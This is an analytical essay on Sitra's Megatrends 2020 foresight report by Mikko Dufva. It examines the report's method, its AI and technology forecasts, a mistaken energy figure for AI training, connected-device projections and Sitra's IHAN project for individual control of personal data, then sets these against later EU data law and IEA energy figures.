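# Sitra's Megatrends 2020 report and its account of technology

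## What the report is and how it was made

*Megatrendit 2020* (Megatrends 2020), by Mikko Dufva, is a foresight report that Sitra, the Finnish Innovation Fund, published in January 2020. Foresight is the organised study of possible futures, usually to help people make decisions now. Dufva describes five large changes that matter for Finland and devotes much of the report to the tensions between them. One of the five is that technology is becoming embedded in everything. Under that heading, Dufva discusses artificial intelligence, who gets to decide on technology, and who owns the data that builds up as people use it.

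Each change has its own chapter, which consists of a list of trends, an essay of a few pages, a boxed example of a project, a page of tensions and a page of charts.

### Sitra and its relation to Parliament

Sitra's full Finnish name, Suomen itsenäisyyden juhlarahasto, commemorates the fiftieth anniversary of Finnish independence, which fell in 1967. The fund first belonged to the Bank of Finland, and an act of 1990 gave it its present name and legal basis. Sitra receives no tax money from the state budget. Its funding comes mainly from returns on capital that Parliament originally gave it. According to Sitra, the law requires it to invest that capital securely and profitably. The fund has at different times financed research, acted as a venture capitalist and run training. Its statutory task is to promote stable and balanced development in Finland, economic growth, and international competitiveness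 and cooperation.

Sitra's governing rules changed on 1 January 2020, the month the report came out. Under the amending act, *Laki Suomen itsenäisyyden juhlarahastosta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2019), Sitra is an independent fund under public law that answers to Parliament. Parliament elects a Supervisory Board of 13 to 17 members, which oversees the administration and decides the principles of the fund's work. The board also appoints the directors, at most three of whom may represent ministries. *Parlamentaarisen Sitra-työryhmän loppuraportti* (2019), a parliamentary working group's final report published by the Ministry of Finance, had proposed a governing body separate from the Bank of Finland's parliamentary supervisors. In 2026 all 14 members of the Supervisory Board are members of Parliament, from eight parties, according to Sitra's *Administration* page. A Sitra report therefore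 comes from a public body close to the legislature, but it is not government policy.

### The author and the two language versions

Mikko Dufva holds a doctorate in technology and was Sitra's leading foresight specialist when the report appeared. Dufva's 2015 doctoral thesis at Aalto University, *Knowledge creation in foresight*, examined how people produce knowledge about the future. Dufva now leads Sitra's foresight team and is a docent in futures studies at Aalto, according to Sitra's page on Dufva.

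Dufva is the only writer named in the Finnish colophon, although the report is often called Sitra's. The same page credits the foresight and strategy team and many other Sitra staff with taking part in the megatrend work. It also lists a five-person sparring group that includes Dufva and Katri Vataja, the director of foresight and strategy. So Dufva wrote the text, but the choice of themes was to some extent collective. The 2023 edition has co-authors, as does *Megatrends 2026*, by Dufva, Kiiski-Kataja and Lähdemäki-Pekkinen.

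The Finnish report is the authoritative text. It contains a one-page English summary, and Sitra also published English versions of the chapters on its website, which now carry a notice that they may be out of date. These versions mostly follow the Finnish closely, but the technology chapter, Dufva's *MEGATREND 4*, omits the charts and the boxed example. A tension that the Finnish text calls "cooperation vs. battle over AI" becomes "The fight over the internet and artificial intelligence" in English, which leaves out cooperation. The English also mistranslates a sentence about how the adoption of technology significantly shapes society, saying instead that technology changes technology.

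The English summary has a subtler slip in how it translates one of the report's terms. Dufva ends the Finnish version by hoping that more people will take *tulevaisuusvalta*, power over the future, for themselves. The report defines this as the power to determine which futures people discuss and who is represented in them. In the English version, Dufva hopes only that people "will take control of the future", and a reader would not guess that the phrase translates a defined term.

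### The five megatrends

Dufva defines a megatrend as a general direction of development made up of several phenomena. People usually see megatrends as global and expect them to continue in the same direction. Megatrends are not meant to be surprising, because they are already under way and will very probably continue tomorrow. Dufva refers readers looking for surprises to weak signals, which are early signs of changes that may or may not become important.

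The introduction, which appears in English in Dufva's *What are megatrends?*, compares megatrends to the characters in a play set in Finland. The audience has already read their names in the programme, so the interest lies in how they affect one another.

| Chapter | Megatrend | Main content | Question it raises for ecological reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ecological reconstruction is urgent | Climate change, loss of species, overuse of resources, waste | (the reference point for the others) |
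| 2 | The population is ageing and diversifying | Longer lives, fewer births, more varied backgrounds and habits | Will the transition be fair, or will it add to inequality? |
| 3 | Relational power is strengthening | Power that comes from connections in a network of states, companies and other bodies | Central decisions or wide participation? |
| 4 | Technology is becoming embedded in everything | AI, data, health technology, engineered organisms, cheaper renewable energy | Does technology help or hinder? |
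| 5 | The economic system is seeking direction | Concentrated wealth, growth at the planet's expense | Is the environment a resource, or is improving it the goal? |

The megatrends are numbered but not ranked, and only the first has a fixed place. Technology is the fourth chapter but comes fifth in the summary and in Sitra's press release, *Here they are*, by Solovjew-Wartiovaara (2019).

Megatrends 2020 puts ecological reconstruction at the centre of its five themes because time is short. Ecological reconstruction means rebuilding society to improve both the state of the environment and human wellbeing. Dufva notes that BIOS, a Finnish research unit, uses the term for rethinking energy production, construction and transport. On the course of 2019, Dufva writes, the climate would warm by 3 to 4 degrees this century, and melting permafrost and collapsing ice would cause further warming that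 people could no longer restrain. The ten years after 2020 are therefore decisive for the climate in a way that they are not for population ageing, for example. If one accepts this, it makes sense to ask whether each of the other megatrends speeds up the rebuilding or slows it down. Dufva grants that plenty of important change has no direct link to the environment. The priority is a judgement about urgency, and a reader who cared most about war or public debt, for example, could put something else at the centre.

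The overview diagram has the shape of a wheel. Four tensions run like spokes from ecological reconstruction to the other megatrends, and these are the questions in the table. Four more run around the rim:

- between population and the economy, the long-term gap in funding the welfare state
- between the economy and technology, changes in work and consumption
- between technology and relational power, power over the future
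- between relational power and population, new "tribes" and communities.

No line connects population and technology in the diagram, although the technology chapter discusses older users. The chapters then break the picture down into 22 more specific tensions.

Dufva places three metatrends behind the megatrends. These are forces still taking shape that cut across the megatrends and change them, and in the comparison with the theatre they are the orchestra. The first is the move into "postnormal times", in which surprises and contradictions become so common that the idea of a normal state is no longer useful. The second is the growing importance of emotions, together with increasingly targeted attempts to influence them. The third is that people are more connected than before, yet lonelier and more divided.

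### How Sitra put the report together

Sitra had published lists of megatrends since 2011, most recently in 2017, and Dufva says the megatrends had hardly changed since then. The emphasis had changed, for instance towards making the environmental transition fair as well as fast.

The team began by reading about twenty recent trend reports in the spring and summer of 2019 and drawing up a preliminary outline of themes. The report lists 23 general sources of very different kinds, including the British Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, a study for the European Union's institutions, a design consultancy's annual trends and a Finnish podcast. The team then filled in the outline using further reports on single subjects.

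Next, Sitra's own staff discussed the themes, uncertainties and tensions in several internal workshops. To supplement the workshops and the reading, Sitra ran a survey that anyone could answer. It asked for three changes, three uncertainties and three tensions, with room for free comments, and drew 144 responses. According to Dufva, these confirmed the choices made and influenced the wording and emphasis, so the survey seems mainly to have adjusted an existing selection. Dufva's English account of the method, *How was the Megatrends 2020 update compiled?*, adds that Sitra reported the survey results separately.

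Megatrends 2020 organizes its material with three frameworks. One is PESTEC, a checklist of political, economic, social, technological, environmental and cultural change, meant to prevent a whole area from being left out by accident. The five megatrends match its categories almost one for one. Only culture has no chapter of its own, but it appears in the others, especially as the change in values that the environmental chapter calls for. The match shows that the coverage is broad, but anyone using the checklist could have arrived at similar headings, so the report's value depends on what Dufva does with them.

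The three-horizons framework sorts change by time and depth. The first horizon is the present, with its strains and declining practices. The second is a period of transition, with new practices, uncertainties and delayed effects. The third covers systemic changes and the vision of a desired society. Weak signals are the first traces of this third horizon today. Dufva does not set energy out this way, but roughly, fossil fuels under pressure would belong to the first horizon, households that produce their own power and sell the surplus to the second, and an energy system that no longer harms the climate to the third.

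The framework that shapes the report most is future-oriented dialectics, the study of tensions between changes. Toni Ahlqvist, who advised Dufva's thesis, wrote a 2018 study of dialectical futures research for the Committee for the Future, the Finnish Parliament's standing committee on long-term change and technology. The report's technology chapter lists the study among its sources. In this framework, when two or more developments meet, they create an opening in which the next direction is undecided. Three things can then happen. In absorption, a much stronger development draws the other into itself and continues with small changes. In synthesis, the two produce a new direction that releases the tension. In a parallax gap, neither gives way, and they continue side by side as a contradictory whole.

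Dufva describes a tension between technology's energy use and its environmental benefits. Digital technology can save energy, for example through smart grids that even out peaks in demand, but it also consumes more and more energy itself. The three outcomes below were worked out here only to show how the framework applies to this tension, and are not forecasts from Sitra's report.

- **Absorption:** Demand for computing turns out to be the stronger force. Efficiency gains continue, but they mostly make computing cheaper, people use more of it, and the savings end up serving the growth. The reverse is possible too, with strict climate policy setting the terms and computing growing only as fast as clean power allows.
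- **Synthesis:** Data centres become a working part of the energy system. They run heavy jobs when wind power is plentiful and pass their waste heat to nearby homes, so that more computing no longer has to mean more emissions.
- **Parallax gap:** Smart grids cut emissions in one place while new data centres raise consumption in another. Governments subsidise both, and each side can point to true figures.

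Dufva's summary describes the same choice in everyday words. Development may go on as before, turn towards something previously out of sight, or stay in a state of tension. Dufva finds this hopeful, since a tension marks a place where people can still affect the result. The cover line, *Tulevaisuus vähän jännittää*, is a pun on this tension. It means roughly that the future makes one a little nervous, and its verb is related to *jännite*, the Finnish word for tension.

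### What the method can support

The method provides good evidence that these five themes were prominent in foresight work around 2019 and that they matter to Finland. It provides weaker evidence that they are the definitive list. Dufva does not claim that the list is complete, and says it should advance discussion of alternative and desirable futures. That is a reasonable aim, but a theme can be useful to discuss without being likely. Agreement among twenty trend reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because such reports tend to draw on the same statistics and on each other. The 144 people who chose to answer an open survey cannot be taken to represent the Finnish public.

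In the lecture for the thesis defence, Dufva had already complained that researchers who study foresight focus on the finished product, ignore the ideas dropped during the process and say little about whose images of the future reach the result. *Megatrendit 2020* does better than many documents of its type because it has a method appendix that lists the steps, but the appendix does not describe who attended the workshops or what they rejected. Sitra also used the report to promote some of its own answers to the problems it described. At least three of the five boxed examples are projects that Sitra itself was running, including its model for a human-driven data economy, in which individuals decide which services may use their data and on what terms.

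The report assigns no probabilities to its megatrends. Most of its dated numbers come from other sources, such as Statistics Finland's population forecast and the market researcher IoT Analytics' projection of connected devices up to 2025. Readers can check those numbers, and whether the things Dufva expected in words came about, but they can't score the report as they would a forecaster. The dialectical framework makes scoring harder still because it includes no measure of how strong a development is. Readers therefore can't use it to predict whether absorption or a parallax gap will follow, and afterwards one of the three labels will nearly always fit.

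Individual claims are hard to trace to their evidence because the report lists its sources by chapter, with no notes in the text. The charts do have credits, and Dufva sometimes names a source in the text. The technology chapter's list has eleven entries, one of them an article by Dufva for Sitra. For a figure on the energy needed to train an AI model, Dufva names researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, but the listed source is a news article in *MIT Technology Review*. Dufva gives no source for the chapter's central prediction, that the spread of AI applications will bring the largest changes in the short term.

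## What the report says about technology and AI

Dufva opens the technology chapter by observing that people have long thought of technological development as fast, but that new technology now also becomes part of society quickly, and partly without anyone noticing. Dufva gives the example of the smartphone, writing that only a few years earlier, a pocket device that connects to satellites and fetches information from another continent to show the way to the nearest café would have belonged in science fiction. "A few years" understates the time, since the iPhone went on sale in 2007, but few people could say when such a device stopped seeming remarkable.

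Dufva argues that changed ways of doing things matter more than the technology itself. A new device alone might only let people do the old thing faster. Dufva expects the largest changes in transport, in the production of goods and food, and in consumption. In this account, transport becomes an electric service that includes self-driving cars, and companies engineer organisms to make raw materials. Food comes from indoor farms and from bioreactors that produce berry purée, as well as from ordinary fields.

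Dufva then points out that all this describes where technology is heading now, and that people can change its direction. They should start from the future they want and ask how technology could help them reach it. In the second half of the chapter, Dufva therefore considers who can use new technology, who gets left behind, and who decides about it. Dufva also wants society to become more resilient to technological surprises, which includes being able to manage for a while without familiar technology. The argument is least developed on how anyone would actually steer a technology. Dufva calls for open discussion, cooperation and answers to ethical questions, but offers little detail beyond a boxed example about personal data.

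Seven trends introduce the chapter:

- **Technology changes ways of operating.** Automation spreads, production can be decentralised, and people deal with each other remotely.
- **AI applications permeate society.**
- **The next wave of digitalisation arrives.** Virtual reality, voice control and connected objects come first, and quantum computers later.
- **Health technology becomes common.** Wearable devices track health, and new treatments edit genes or the body's microbes.
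- **Programmed organisms become common in production.** Modified yeast can already make silk, for example.
- **Renewable energy gets cheaper.**
- **Understanding technology matters more.** People and states need to know about data rights, the influence of algorithms and cybercrime.

### The change since 2016

Four years earlier, Sitra had put technology first among three megatrends, under the heading "Technology changes everything". Kiiski Kataja (2016), in *Megatrends 2016*, wrote that technology was advancing faster than ever and compared the change with the industrial revolution and the arrival of electricity. The 2016 heading describes technology as acting on everything else, while the Finnish heading of 2020, *Teknologia sulautuu kaikkeen*, uses a verb meaning "merge" or "blend into". The verb suggests that technology becomes hard to tell apart from its surroundings, which fits the point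 about people not noticing it.

The two texts differ less than their headings do. Kiiski Kataja also wrote that people's values affect which technologies advance, and that those technologies affect people's values in turn. Both writers want ordinary citizens to take part in the discussion.

The 2016 memo and the 2020 report differ more in the risks they discuss. The 2016 memo discusses jobs at length and compares Instagram, which had 12 employees when Facebook bought it, with Kodak, which had more than 140,000 at its peak. In 2020 most of that subject moved to the chapter on the economy. Kiiski Kataja also reported the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that AI could wipe out humanity, by accident or on purpose, and that its developers might create such a system without noticing. The memo adds that many experts wanted world politics to treat these questions as seriously as nuclear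 weapons. The 2020 technology chapter includes neither Bostrom's warning nor the comparison with nuclear weapons.

### The forecast about AI

Megatrends 2020 briefly surveys emerging technologies, drawing on a report by the Committee for the Future and a study for the European Commission. The study's candidates include chips that imitate the brain, biodegradable sensors and 3D-printed objects that change shape. But Dufva expects the spread of AI applications to bring the largest changes in the shorter term, though the report gives no date for this. Dufva predicts that AI will permeate society as the internet did.

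According to Megatrends 2020, the spread of AI means that there will be more and more algorithms that use large amounts of data and are trained for a particular task. It does not mean that AI will become self-aware or think like a human. A face-recognition algorithm trained on millions of photographs, for instance, might be useless for translating a letter.

Dufva attributes the spread of AI to more accessible and plentiful data, better connections between people and devices, greater computing capacity and improved algorithms. Dufva's examples of what will become more common are speech recognition, facial recognition, automated traffic, conversational robots and recommendation systems.

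People will also give computer programs more power to decide. Dufva connects this with concern about whether anyone can understand how the programs work. The list of trends adds the questions of who is liable for a wrong decision and whether the data is biased. If a bank had treated some groups unfairly, for example, a program trained on its past lending could learn to do the same. The chapter covers these problems in only a sentence or two.

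The chapter also does not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of an advanced AI system. The passage on resilience comes closest, but its examples are power grids, information networks and people's skills. Dufva rules out self-aware AI, but this does not address Bostrom's worry that a very capable system could be dangerous if it pursues the wrong goal, whether or not it is self-aware.

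### How the forecast held up

Dufva was right about the spread of AI, and the comparison with the internet was a good one. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, follows AI because of its electricity use. In April 2026 it noted in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the major providers of AI models had reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year before. The full report, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), says it is already commonplace for AI to carry out multi-step tasks.

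Of the individual examples, conversational robots have advanced the most, probably more than most readers in 2020 would have guessed. Automated traffic has advanced more slowly. Driverless taxis operate in some cities, but people still drive nearly all cars themselves. Dufva benefited here from not giving dates, whereas Kiiski Kataja had reprinted a World Economic Forum timeline in which self-driving cars would reach the mainstream in 2026.

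The report's description of what would spread has aged less well. Developers of a task-specific system train it on data for one task and have to start again for a new one. Developers of a large language model train it on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and the model picks up abilities that people can apply to many tasks, often just by describing what they want. The same model can summarise a contract, write a program and explain a tax form. Much of the specialising happens after training, in the instructions and the software around the model.

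This change was close when Dufva wrote. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) called OpenAI's GPT-2 a "general-purpose" encoder of text and noted its strong results on question-answering tests it had not been specifically trained for. The chapter's figure for AI's energy use comes from this study. OpenAI trained the much larger GPT-3 in 2020, the year Dufva's report came out. Patterson and colleagues' *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) noted that such a model can handle a new task after seeing a few examples, without being retrained.

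It would be unfair to judge Dufva harshly for this. The forecast was about the short term, and for almost three years, until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most of the AI that people met was of the kind described. Recommendation systems and facial recognition are still widespread. The four drivers were also well chosen, since more data, more computing power and better algorithms produced the general models too. But the passage describes only two kinds of AI, a collection of narrow tools and a machine with a mind like ours, and today's models fit neither description. They do a very wide range of intellectual work, whether or not they think as people do or are aware of anything.

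The difference between narrow and general systems also affects the concerns that Dufva raised. With a narrow system, an inspector can at least ask what data it learned from and whether that data suits its one job. When thousands of companies build services on the same general model, a flaw in the model can affect all of those services, and it is harder to say whether the developer or the company using the model should be responsible for the result.

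### The energy needed to train one algorithm

Citing researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Dufva writes in the chapter that training a single AI algorithm takes up to 600 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, depending on its complexity. The figure goes back to Strubell and colleagues, who estimated the energy used to train several language-processing models. They measured the hardware's power draw while training a model, multiplied it by the training time that the model's developers had reported, and multiplied the result by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads in a typical data centre.

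Their largest result, 656 MWh, was for something other than training one model. It was for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out a great many designs for a neural network to find a good one. Google researchers had run such a search to improve machine translation, and it had taken 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues calculated that this would keep a machine with eight graphics processors busy for 274,120 hours, or about 31 years. At roughly 1,515 watts, the sum is

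1.515 kW × 274,120 hours × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kWh.

Ordinary training took far less energy. The same table lists 201 kWh for one large Transformer, the type of network the search was meant to improve, and 1,507 kWh for BERT, a well-known language model of the time. Dufva's figure for one algorithm is about 400 times the energy used to train BERT. The phrase "depending on complexity" does not explain the gap, because a search and a training run are different tasks.

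The estimate for the search was itself much too high. Patterson and colleagues, who had Google's measurements, found that the search had used 200 of Google's specialised chips for 6.8 days and consumed 7.5 MWh. The main error was that Strubell and colleagues assumed full-size training throughout, when the researchers had tested the candidate designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best ones. This made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average organisation. Google's efficient chips and data centres account for the rest of the gap, and the emissions estimate was 88 times too high for Google.

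Patterson and colleagues were fairly gentle about it. The original description of the search did not make it obvious that the task was small, and they recommended that researchers publish their own energy use so that others need not guess. They also noted that the popular press had mistaken the energy used in a search for the energy used to train one model. They compared a search to the computer simulations that engineers run once to design an efficient light bulb, which nobody would add to the footprint of every bulb sold. Training one later Google model with the improved design saved about 15 times the emissions that the search had caused.

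| Computation | Energy (MWh) | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large Transformer | 0.2 | 2019 |
| Training BERT | 1.5 | 2019 |
| Architecture search, first estimate | 656 | 2019 |
| Architecture search, recalculated | 7.5 | 2021 |
| Training Google's T5 | 86 | 2021 |
| Training GPT-3 | 1,287 | 2021 |

Dufva could not have known about a recalculation from 2021, but the difference between a search and a training run was already clear in the 2019 paper, and someone who had gone back to it would probably have caught the mistake. Although 600 MWh was wrong for the models of 2019, training GPT-3, the best-known model of 2020, took more than twice that much, as the last row of the table shows.

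The accompanying claim about Bitcoin is wrong only in the English translation. In the Finnish original, Dufva cites the website Digiconomist for the estimate that Bitcoin causes as much carbon dioxide as Denmark. The English version equates Bitcoin's energy consumption with Denmark's carbon footprint, but the two cannot be equal because energy is measured in watt-hours and a carbon footprint in tonnes.

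### Technology as help and as harm

Dufva weighs technology's environmental benefits against its energy use, which was growing strongly, especially for AI and blockchains. The benefits Dufva lists include smart grids, AI that improves energy efficiency, blockchains that trace where a product's materials came from, and biodegradable sensors that gather environmental data.

A sharp rise in energy use was not yet visible across data centres as a whole. Patterson and colleagues cite a study in *Science* that found data centres' global energy use had risen by only 6% since 2010, while their computing capacity had grown by 550%, because better equipment had offset nearly all the growth. A sceptic in 2020 could reasonably have replied to Dufva that earlier predictions of an explosion had not come true.

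It has since begun. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the IEA, 17% more than the year before and slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity. The total includes other work, such as storing files and streaming video, but consumption in data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50% in the same year. In April 2026 the IEA expected data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030. By November its main figure had risen to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

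This happened although AI became far more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. A simple text question now typically takes less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. But more people use AI, and for more demanding work. Generating video, or having a model reason at length or act as an agent, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. Training one model, which was Dufva's example, is only part of this demand. Of the three outcomes that future-oriented dialectics allows, the record so far looks most like absorption, with efficiency gains feeding further growth.

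There is also evidence that AI can help, though more of it is about potential. The IEA calculates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That equals about 3,600 TWh, several times what data centres are likely to use in 2030, although much of the saving would be in fuel and heat rather than electricity. The saving depends on removing barriers to wider use of AI, and energy companies told the IEA that their largest barrier was a lack of digital skills. If AI speeds up economic growth, the extra activity could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the saving.

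The IEA concludes that energy policy and energy technology will affect demand much more than any growth from AI. This supports Dufva's view that the outcome is open. The English summary of the 2020 report likewise says that technology may offer solutions "provided that it is managed appropriately".

### The forecast of connected devices

The chapter's most precise forecast is in a chart of the number of devices connected to the internet, based on a 2018 projection by IoT Analytics. The projected total for 2025 is 34.2 billion. Of these, 21.5 billion belong to the internet of things (IoT), the network of everyday and industrial objects, such as meters, machines and thermostats, that send and receive data. The other 12.7 billion are devices such as phones and computers.

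The forecast for IoT devices was very accurate. In *State of enterprise IoT* (2026), IoT Analytics counted 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, less than 2% below the projection. The chart projected 18.5 billion for 2024, the same as the firm's later count, which IoT Business News reported in *State of IoT 2025* (2025). The newer figures leave out phones and computers, so they cannot be used to check the projected total of 34.2 billion, which includes them.

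However, the firm that made the forecast also counted the devices, and the total depends heavily on what one counts. In *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, Saunders (2026) uses forecasts by another research firm, Analysys Mason, and puts the number of IoT connections in 2025 at just over 4 billion. Because the estimates differ so much, the chart is better evidence of steady growth than of the number of devices.

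The chart is also weak evidence for the chapter's argument. Dufva argues that changed ways of doing things matter more than technology, then uses the chart to illustrate technology merging into society. The chart counts devices, so it includes a thousand new sensors in a factory that otherwise runs as before, but not a family's new habit of asking a chatbot about its health on a phone it already owns.

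## Data, platform companies, democracy and wellbeing

In the technology chapter, Dufva asks who gets to decide on technology: companies, states, citizens or perhaps all of them together. In the Finnish text, this question matters because the adoption of technology shapes society. The English sentence is mistranslated and omits this reason.

Dufva does not choose among the answers. The Finnish heading above the question sets companies against states, and citizens appear only in the text below it. Dufva advises looking beyond single technologies to the ecosystems they form. For example, a government can regulate a banking app, but the company behind a phone's operating system still decides what the app must do to be allowed into its app store.

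The chapter on relational power helps explain how companies gained so much influence. In Dufva's account, the connections that give an actor power can be economic, military, technological or cultural, and companies, cities and lobbyists have them as well as states. A trade war therefore tests which side would lose more if cooperation ended. By the same reasoning, a company that others depend on can influence technology policy even if nobody gave it the authority to do so.

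This makes it harder to say who should decide. Dufva asks how global institutions, which consist of states, could include companies and cities and still become stronger. Dufva also cites the political scientist Yascha Mounk on how international bodies often work technocratically, which creates a tension between rule by the people and rule by experts. Rules made in Brussels may be strong enough to bind a large company and still feel remote to the people they protect. Some citizens want officials to consult them more, some want to decide important questions directly, and a significant share oppose giving citizens a larger role.

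The evidence for corporate power is a chart of the ten largest technology companies by market value on 31 March 2019, based on figures from the accounting firm PwC. Seven are American: Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Facebook, Intel and Cisco. Alibaba and Tencent are Chinese, Samsung Electronics is South Korean, and none is European. The chart is good evidence that the industry's wealth is concentrated in a few companies and mostly in one country. It is weaker evidence of who holds power, because market value reflects the profits investors expect, while power in Dufva's sense comes from connections. For example, the Dutch company ASML was too small for the list, but chipmakers cannot make the most advanced chips without its machines.

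### Power over the future and the pace of law

Dufva then moves from technology to the broader question of who has power over the future, and therefore who frames the discussion. For example, if a city's planners talk only about how to make room for self-driving cars, a debate about trams never comes up, and nobody has to forbid it. A carmaker that supplied the forecasts and the vocabulary would then have influenced the decision before anyone voted.

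The idea is useful, but Dufva gives no example of anyone exercising this power and no way to tell how much of it anyone has. Sitra presumably has some of this power itself, since other organisations use its megatrends in their planning.

Dufva also writes that fast-moving technology needs regulation and the use of data needs fair rules, but legislation struggles to keep up. The report gives no example. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, had applied since May 2018 and gave people rights to see, correct, delete and move data about themselves.

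Sitra's later experience suggests that the law lagged more in its effects than in its wording. Parikka, Härkönen and Sinipuro (2021), in *A fair data economy is built upon collaboration*, wrote that the GDPR had laid a solid foundation but that people still lacked the tools to use their rights. Suomalainen, in *Fixing the data economy requires time and co-operation*, wrote that the GDPR had not solved the problem of unclear privacy and cookie policies. People who want to read a news article will usually click whatever closes the cookie banner.

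### China, the United States and Europe

Dufva writes that China, the United States and Europe differ widely on who owns data and how to adopt AI. Technology has become an instrument of geopolitical power because societies depend on networks and digital services. Dufva therefore wants people to pay attention to who owns patents and digital infrastructure, as well as who owns data. Companies and states are competing for the gains from data and AI, and one way to win is to set the practices that others must follow.

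The report does not describe the three lines. A common simplification is that companies decide in the United States, the state decides in China, and Europe starts from the rights of the individual. This was roughly right in 2020, when the United States had no general federal privacy law, but it fits less well now. In 2021 China passed a personal data law that resembles the GDPR in several respects, though it does far less to restrain the state.

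Sitra saw the divergence partly as a matter of Europe catching up with the United States and China. Its *Fair data economy* calls those two countries the front runners and presents European values as the foundation for Europe's own model. Parikka and colleagues expected rules based on fairness and trust to give European companies a competitive advantage, but reported that the companies felt more restricted than their American and Chinese rivals. They acknowledged that the effect on competitiveness was still a guess.

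### IHAN and individual control of data

The chapter's concrete answer is its boxed example, IHAN, Sitra's 2018–2021 project for a human-driven data economy. In the box, Dufva describes the problem as one of control, because companies and other organisations collect data about people every day and mostly control what they collect. Platform companies grow by owning such data, and the data economy largely depends on individuals giving up their rights to it.

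"Ownership" is an awkward word for data, because several parties can hold and use the same data at once. A shop and its customer, for example, can both have the record of a purchase without taking it from each other. The individual control that IHAN aimed for was therefore closer to giving permission to use data than to owning it.

Parikka and colleagues trace this model to MyData, a movement that began in Finland and seeks to balance the interests of people and organisations. The project's technical work covered identity, consent and logging, which work together when, for example, a person wants an exercise app to use the heart-rate data that a watch manufacturer holds.

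1. The app and the manufacturer establish that they are dealing with the same person.
2. The person agrees that the app may use the heart-rate data, for instance for three months and only to plan exercise.
3. The manufacturer releases that data to the app.
4. A log records what moved, who received it and which permission covered it.

A person could then move data to a better service without handing over everything else. Companies would have to agree on common formats and rules, and much of the work went into this. Parikka et al. and Sitra reported that the project had mixed results.

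| Original aim | What came of it by 2021 |
|---|---|
| Rules and a technical model for sharing data by consent across Europe | A blueprint, a European pre-standard, 15 technical pilots and a testbed, but no single solution ready for general use |
| More influence for individuals | Two rounds of surveys, a study of where people's data goes and an online test, while public trust in the use of data kept falling |
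| Finland as a pioneer | A rulebook, a self-assessment tool and a business programme, while small companies still found it hard to see the opportunities |
| Spreading the model in Europe | Policy proposals, a part in the Gaia-X data infrastructure project and the coordination of a health-data project among 25 countries |

The study of where data goes is perhaps the best evidence that the problem was real. Two weeks of data about one person was equivalent to more than 400,000 A4 pages and went to an average of about a hundred companies. The number of recipients also points to a weakness in the remedy, since nobody can consider a hundred companies carefully. Parikka and colleagues described consumers' interest in the fair use of their data as sporadic. Many people liked the idea of a label for fair services, but companies valued it much less, and a shrinking share of them supported it.

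The rulebook, a set of model terms for organisations that share data, lasted best and had reached version 3.0 by June 2025. According to Sitra's *The rulebook provides guidelines and models for data spaces*, the new guidance is for "data spaces", shared arrangements that often serve a single industry. A Finnish farm-data project, IFDEA (2024), adapted the rulebook for agriculture. Such agreements can be valuable, but they do not amount to the change described in the box, in which the individual would set the terms.

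### Platform monopolies and EU law

In the chapter on the economy, Dufva contrasts a human-driven data economy with platform monopolies. Dufva writes that digitalisation has sped up the concentration of wealth and produced these monopolies, but that a strong reaction against them is growing. The counterforces include IHAN's model, peer-to-peer services, and platform cooperatives owned by their users or workers. Dufva does not say which side will prevail.

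The report's evidence doesn't justify the word "monopoly". It includes no market shares, and a company can be very large without being the only choice. The concern is still reasonable, because a platform becomes more useful as more people join it. This also limits what IHAN could have achieved, since a person who could take their photographs to a new social network would still leave their friends behind. Weakening a dominant platform would probably also require services to work with each other, so that people on different networks could stay in touch.

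EU law has since adopted parts of both approaches. The Data Governance Act, which began to apply in September 2023, covers intermediaries that pass data between people and companies, and bars them from using it for their own purposes. IHAN needed similar intermediaries. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to let users transfer their data continuously and to get consent before combining personal data from different services. The Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, lets the user of a connected product, such as a car, pass the data it generates to an independent repair shop.

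These laws give people in 2026 more control than they had in 2020, at least on paper. But the European Commission has begun to favour lighter rules. In November 2025 it proposed merging the Data Governance Act into the Data Act and easing parts of the GDPR, including the rules behind cookie banners. Legislators were considering the proposal in 2026. The European Health Data Space, for which Sitra coordinated preparatory work, became law in 2025, though most of its rules apply only from 2029. It will let researchers use health records unless the patient opts out, whereas IHAN's model would have required the patient's consent first.

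### Data, disinformation and democracy

Dufva writes in the overview that data could add a good deal to economic competitiveness but has so far served more as a tool of power and abuse, for example in elections. Taken literally, this compares all the good uses of data with all the bad ones, and the report has no figures for either.

Such figures would be hard to find even now. According to *Evaluating the Data Economy* (2024), a study by the Finnish economic research institute Etla, estimating the data economy's size and impact more precisely would require changes in accounting and new data collection. Parikka and colleagues cite an EU forecast that the EU's data economy would grow to over 800 billion euros, about 6% of its whole economy. But monetary value is a poor measure of impact, because revenue from an intrusive advertisement counts the same as revenue from a useful service.

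Everyday uses of data also count against the claim. Dufva's own technology chapter gives the example of using a phone to find a café, which depends on data about maps, businesses and the phone's location. Banks were using data to detect fraud, and hospitals were using it to plan care. The claim is easier to defend if it means that large platforms had gained more power from data than the public had gained control over it.

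The report names no election. The best-known case at the time was Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of them without their consent. This was a serious abuse of data, but it does not prove that the data changed votes. Britain's data protection regulator found in 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods, and that some of its own people doubted their reliability.

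The report connects data and online media to democracy in two ways. One is persuasion through emotion, which is part of the metatrend about feelings. Dufva argues that plentiful data about behaviour and better algorithms let campaigners tailor emotional appeals more precisely. Extreme ideas that provoke strong feelings then become more visible, and people start to think in either-or terms.

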